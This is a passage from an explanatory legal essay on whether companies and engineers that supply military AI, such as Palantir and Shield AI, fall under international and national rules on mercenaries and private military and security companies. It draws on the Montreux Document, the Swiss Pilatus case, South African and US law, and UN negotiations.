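Because so few people meet the treaty definition, the UN Working Group also studies "mercenary-related actors", meaning people and organisations that share many of the characteristics of mercenaries and create similar risks. The term is not binding, and the Working Group insists on judging each case in its context. It can cover people who plainly fail a treaty condition. In 2020, for example, the Working Group observed that a foreign soldier recruited at high pay to operate new military equipment meets many of the criteria, although membership of the armed forces takes that soldier outside Article 47.

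The 2020 report discusses "cyber mercenaries", private actors who provide military and security services in cyberspace. These services may be defensive, such as protecting a client's networks, or offensive, such as weakening an enemy's military capabilities. The Working Group considers that people who carry out cyberattacks may be engaged in mercenary-related activity, and in mercenary activity itself if they meet every condition. "Cyber mercenary" is therefore not a new legal status, and a hacker working from home for his own country's army is not a mercenary.

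The same report also covers drones and autonomous weapons, which are closer to military AI. The Working Group writes that contractors maintain and operate drones but do not necessarily decide whom to kill or capture. Companies that build autonomous systems may also be responsible for maintaining and operating them during hostilities. The Working Group is concerned that such arrangements spread decisions among many people and make it harder to assign responsibility for violations. It discusses these companies as part of the demand for private military services and does not classify all of them as mercenary-related.

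A further Working Group report, in 2021, covered military and security services in cyberspace. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation, praised the Working Group for its broad approach to definitions, which it said suited cyberspace. It also quoted the Working Group's reminder that recruiting private actors for such services "does not relieve States of their obligations under international law". This reminder concerns the responsibility of states and does not change the status of an individual programmer.

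The Working Group's 2025 report concerns proxies, which it defines for its own purposes as people or organisations that act on behalf of someone else. The report lists planning military operations, identifying targets, operating drones and directing drone attacks among the tasks that states give to mercenaries and related actors. It also lists hacking, espionage and "algorithmic warfare" in cyberspace. JURIST's *UN experts warn of growing use of ‘proxy actors’ in both war and peacetime* (2025) reports that the warning extended to private military and security companies.

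Target identification is the task on that list closest to the work of AI companies. An employee who runs searches to find targets for a foreign army is doing that task. A company that sells the army software for its own officers to use is further from it, because the officers identify the targets. The UN Working Group also acknowledges that the existing treaties are limited on nationality, residence, pay and combat, and says that their provisions on mercenaries do not cover related actors or private military companies.

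Technology became the main subject in 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Call for inputs* (2026) records that the Working Group invited evidence on how mercenaries, related actors and private military and security companies use technology, for a report to the Human Rights Council's September session. Whether a company becomes one of these actors by supplying technology to an army is a separate question.

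Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, has argued in a submission to the Working Group that some data-analytics and infrastructure providers could qualify as the kind of actors the Group monitors. This is plausible under the Working Group's flexible terms, particularly if a provider's staff help to run operations. But a company cannot be a mercenary under Article 47, because the conditions on personal motives, residence, military service and pay relative to soldiers of similar rank make sense only for human beings. An individual employee would have to meet all six conditions, and anyone whose job was to keep servers running would fail the one on recruitment and normally the one on direct participation.

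## Do the rules on private military and security companies cover their employers?

A company cannot be a mercenary under Article 47, but it can be a private military and security company (PMSC). The main international text on PMSCs is the Montreux Document. Seventeen governments completed it in Montreux in September 2008, after talks that Switzerland and the ICRC started in 2006. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Ukraine took part in the drafting, but Russia, Israel and Iran did not. According to *The Montreux Document* by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 61 states and three international organisations now support the document.

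Supporting the Montreux Document creates no new legal duties for a state. The first part restates the duties states already have under international humanitarian law, human rights law and customary international law. The second part lists good practices, which no state is obliged to follow.

### Three ways to sell military AI

*The Montreux Document* (ICRC, 2009) defines private military and security companies as private businesses that provide military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". Palantir therefore can't avoid the definition by calling itself a software company. The listed services include armed guarding, prisoner detention, "maintenance and operation of weapons systems", and advising or training local forces. The list is open-ended, and the definition sets no minimum share of a company's business that these services must make up.

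If an army buys a licence for targeting software and its own staff install and run it, the company has sold a product, as a rifle maker does, and is probably not a PMSC. But few sales of military AI are likely to be this simple. Mouratidi compares buying military AI to buying a service, because the models need continual monitoring and retraining. Some states would prefer to do all the maintenance themselves after the sale, but say they lack the expertise.

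A supplier that retrains an army's AI model from its own offices is maintaining software for the army, but not necessarily a weapons system. The flight software of an armed drone is part of a weapon. A targeting program like Maven helps identify targets but isn't built into the weapon, and the Montreux definition doesn't settle whether such a program counts as part of a weapons system.

The case is stronger if the company sends engineers to work at the customer's site as well as licensing the software. Worker C trains Ukrainian crews to fly the company's drones, and training local forces is one of the listed services. Worker B's employer fits the definition less clearly, because "local forces" suggests the forces of the country where the company operates, and B works for an American command in the Gulf. That employer would have to meet the definition by providing maintenance, or because the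 list is not exhaustive. The question predates AI. Mouratidi recalls that IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain the US military's data-processing equipment.

A company whose employees fly drones for an army is a PMSC under almost any reading of the term. If the drones are armed, as worker D's are, the company is operating weapons systems. An unarmed surveillance drone may not be a weapons system, but flying reconnaissance for an army is still a military service in the ordinary sense. Shield AI is best known as a manufacturer, but it probably acts as a PMSC when it operates V-BATs for the US military.

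### What follows for states and staff

Calling a company a PMSC doesn't trigger a licence requirement or a penalty under the document. The practical effects depend on three groups of states, and one country may belong to more than one group.

| State | Existing duties include | Recommended practices include |
|---|---|---|
| The state that hires the company | Making sure, as far as it can, that the company respects IHL and trains its staff in it | Deciding which services not to outsource, in view of the risk that staff will take a direct part in hostilities |
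| The state where the work is done | Making sure, as far as it can, that companies on its territory respect IHL | Requiring companies to obtain a licence, and deciding which services to allow |
| The company's home state | Making sure, as far as it can, that its own companies respect IHL | Setting up a system to authorise services |

In B's case, the United States is both the hiring state and the home state, and the Gulf country that hosts the command is the state where the work is done. In C's case, the work is done in Ukraine. The hiring state is Ukraine if it bought the service itself, or the United States if the US government placed the contract.

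A state is responsible for its contractors' conduct only in some cases, such as when it gave them specific instructions or exercised effective control over what they did. This matters most for D, who carries out attacks personally. If B's faulty retraining contributes to an unlawful strike, the strike is still an act of the US armed forces, so the United States is responsible for it.

Company managers may be criminally liable if they fail to control staff who commit international crimes. Liability requires effective authority over those staff, which a contract alone doesn't establish. An engineering manager in California whose employees take daily orders from a colonel might lack that authority.

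The document leaves each worker's own status to IHL, including the prisoner-of-war rule in Article 4A(4). Classifying Palantir as a PMSC would therefore not determine whether an enemy could lawfully attack any of the company's engineers.

Under one recommended practice, states that hire PMSCs should require the companies' staff to be personally identifiable while they work, if security allows, and clearly distinguishable from public authorities. This would make a practical difference to embedded engineers, because an engineer in military-style clothing at a headquarters may be hard to tell from a soldier.

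### A code written for guards

The 2010 International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers addresses companies directly. It is voluntary, and an association in Geneva oversees the companies that join.

According to Mouratidi, the code arguably covers companies that supply military AI. Its definition of security services includes "operational and logistical support for armed or security forces", with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance among the examples. A company that flies reconnaissance drones for an army easily fits that definition, and one whose engineers help a command analyse drone video probably does too. A company that sells only a licence can argue that it just supplies the tool and the army does the surveillance.

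The code may offer little even where it applies. Mouratidi quotes another scholar, Lubin, who describes it as "largely tethered to a kinetic paradigm of risk", meaning that it deals mainly with armed people on the ground. The code's definition can cover a company even if its rules do not address that company's main risks. Rules on when a guard may shoot do not help an engineer decide how many false alarms a targeting model may produce. Mouratidi argues that AI companies exert influence through their choices about data, software design and interfaces, which shape what an army sees of the battlefield but do not themselves involve force.

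Customers can make the voluntary code a commercial requirement. Swiss embassies in dangerous regions may hire only security companies that belong to the association, according to FDFA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and some companies have joined as a result. This puts pressure on firms that guard embassies, but software companies would face it only if defence ministries set a similar condition for AI contracts.

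### Switzerland: support for foreign armies

Some national laws bind companies. Switzerland's Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad, in force since September 2015, applies to companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland, to those based or managed there, and to the people who work for them. Journalists often call it the "mercenary law", but it covers much more than Article 47 does.

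A company must declare such services to the foreign ministry. The ministry reviews any activity that might conflict with the aims of the act, which include Swiss neutrality, foreign policy and respect for international law. If it finds a conflict, it must ban the activity. The act also prohibits outright taking a direct part in hostilities abroad. If D worked for a Swiss company, D's flights would be unlawful under Swiss law even if D met none of the conditions for being a mercenary.

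The act also covers operational and logistical support for foreign armed forces. In a case about the aircraft maker Pilatus, Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil B-3427/2019* (2021), the Federal Administrative Court cited the government's explanatory report on the act and said this support includes repairing, maintaining and upgrading equipment, and building and operating infrastructure. The work must be clearly connected with the tasks of the armed forces. Repairs under an ordinary warranty do not count.

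Pilatus had sold 80 PC-21 training aircraft, with related support, to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Ammann and Zumofen, *Im Ausland erbrachte Sicherheitsdienstleistungen, der Fall Pilatus*, 2023). Both countries were fighting in Yemen. In June 2019 the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) banned Pilatus from providing services in either country and gave it 90 days to stop. The department classified technical support, spare-parts management and fault repair as logistical support for armed forces (FDFA, 2019). The ban did not cover similar work in Qatar and Jordan.

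Pilatus contested the ban with arguments that a software company could also make. It said it served local civilian maintenance firms and not the air forces, that the training aircraft played no part in the war, and that its staff had to carry out difficult repairs and complex software updates on site. It also objected that one federal authority had prohibited support services that another had already licensed.

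The court suspended the ban in September 2019 and annulled it on procedural grounds in January 2021. It rejected the argument about civilian intermediaries, because the act requires only that the service relate to the tasks of the armed forces. It found that Pilatus was not taking a direct part in the Yemen war. But it held that the case raised important interests of state, because Pilatus has more than 2,000 employees in Stans and maintains the Swiss army's own PC-21s, so the ministry should have referred it to the Federal Council, the Swiss government. The court sent the case back without deciding whether a ban would be lawful.

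Federal prosecutors dropped the criminal case against Pilatus because they concluded that it had not needed to report its Saudi services, according to 1815.ch's *Strafverfahren gegen Pilatus eingestellt*. The affair therefore produced no final judgment that servicing a foreign air force's training aircraft can justify a ban.

It did produce narrower rules. Both chambers of parliament backed motions to amend the act, and the government revised the accompanying ordinance with effect from January 2021. According to guidelines from the ministry (EDA), companies no longer have to declare services closely connected with an export. A later official review, EDA and SECO's *IDAG zur Überprüfung der Revision der Verordnung*, gives the example of a company that services a civilian helicopter for a foreign army, which it no longer has to declare. Servicing a combat helicopter still falls within the definition,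 though an exemption may apply. By analogy, the act would more readily cover engineers who maintain targeting software than those who maintain an army's payroll system.

The Pilatus ban also depended on where the work took place. Staff had to leave the two countries, but Pilatus could keep working from Switzerland under its export licence, providing warranty support, product improvements and help to maintenance firms. Distinguishing by location makes less sense for AI than for aircraft, which someone has to repair by hand. An engineer in Zurich can retrain the same model as a colleague at a headquarters in the Gulf.

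Intelligence work can also bring a company under the act. The ministry's guidelines, updated in 2025, define it as the targeted and systematic collection, analysis or transfer of non-public information, including military information. A company that analysed drone footage from Zurich for a foreign army could meet this definition. A company that wrote the software but left the analysis to the army would have a good argument that the definition didn't cover it.

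### The review of Palantir

The ministry turned its attention to Palantir after questions from journalists and because of reports about the use of the company's products in Gaza. Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Warum Palantir zum Risiko für die Schweiz wird*, an article in the magazine Republik, that the ministry was examining whether Palantir had to declare its work in Zurich, where about 60 people develop and sell its software.

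Palantir's executives said the Zurich staff worked on Foundry, whose customers are mostly civilian, and not on Gotham, the platform that armies and police mainly use. They acknowledged that armed forces can use Foundry too, according to Swissinfo's *Why Palantir is becoming a risky bet for Switzerland*. The company said it did no business directly related to Israel from Zurich. The Swiss export-control authority saw no breach of its rules because they contain no specific controls on AI.

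On that account, most of the Zurich developers resemble worker A, who improves a general product and supports no particular army. That would change if they maintained a foreign military's installation or regularly solved problems for its operators. The test under the act is whether a service supports armed forces, a much lower threshold than direct participation in hostilities. A developer could therefore be fully protected from attack even though the employer had to declare the work.

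No outcome of the examination is publicly known. The ministry's annual report lists one formal review that began in 2025 and was still open at the end of the year, but it doesn't name the company, so it may not be Palantir. The ministry banned no activities that year. Palantir also had a legal dispute with the magazine Republik in the Zurich Commercial Court, and Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026) reports that Palantir decided not to appeal. That case concerned the magazine's reporting and did not settle whether the act applies.

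The ministry opened 26 formal reviews in 2019, the year of the Pilatus ban, but no more than three in any year since. In 2025, 21 companies declared 82 activities, and the ministry found that another 68 did not need declaring. It also filed a criminal complaint over a possible breach of the prohibition on direct participation, but did not name those involved.

### South Africa and the United States

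South Africa's Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 requires South African companies, citizens and permanent residents to get government approval to give military assistance to a party to an armed conflict. Assistance includes advice, training, help with obtaining equipment, and logistical, intelligence or operational support. It also includes other acts that further a party's military interests, except humanitarian and civilian activities.

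All three kinds of sale could require approval under this wording, including a licence sold without staff if the software is meant for the war. The act also applies to individuals abroad, so a South African engineer who did C's job in Kyiv for an American employer would need approval even if the employer had no connection with South Africa.

The act bans all mercenary activity, which it defines as direct participation as a combatant in armed conflict for private gain. This definition does not depend on how the person's pay compares with a soldier's, and it does not exclude nationals of the warring states. A South African in D's position would find it much harder to escape this definition than the one in Article 47. Parliament passed a stricter replacement in 2006, but successive governments did not bring it into force for well over a decade.

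American rules focus on the tasks that contractors perform. The Defense Department's Instruction 1100.22, which divides work among soldiers, officials and contractors, reserves combat for government personnel but allows contractors to give technical advice on weapons systems, even in direct support of combat. B may therefore keep Maven running during a campaign, but the department could not hire D to choose and strike targets. Under the department's standard contract terms, contractors who deploy abroad with US forces may use deadly force only in self-defence, though security guards have wider permission.

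These limits don't match the boundary of direct participation in hostilities. B could comply with every American rule while helping to identify a target for a planned strike, and Iran could still lawfully attack B during that work. C's employer is subject to a different control, the American arms-export rules, which require a company to get State Department approval before it trains foreign forces or helps them use military equipment.

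### The UN negotiations

National laws differ so much that a company may be able to choose a home state with few restrictions. An international treaty could reduce this problem, but governments have long disagreed about whether to have one. In 2010 the UN Working Group on mercenaries proposed a convention that defined military services broadly enough to cover most work on military AI. The definition included intelligence, satellite surveillance, unmanned flights, technical support to armed forces and the transfer of knowledge with military applications.

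The Human Rights Council voted that year to set up an intergovernmental group to consider a binding instrument. Supporters included Russia, China and South Africa's African neighbours on the Council. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Ukraine voted against, and Switzerland abstained. Many opponents preferred to build on the Montreux Document and the code of conduct. When the Council created a new group in 2017 to negotiate a regulatory framework, it left open whether the framework would be binding.

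That group held its fifth formal session in April 2025 and an informal meeting in December. According to the FDFA, Switzerland also discussed proposals for a future instrument with other governments and helped organise a separate event on what PMSCs do in cyberspace during conflicts. The effect on AI companies will depend largely on whether negotiators define military services by the presence of armed staff or include technical support and intelligence, as the 2010 proposal did. A broad definition could cover the employers of B, C and D, and even a company that maintains targeting software entirely from home.
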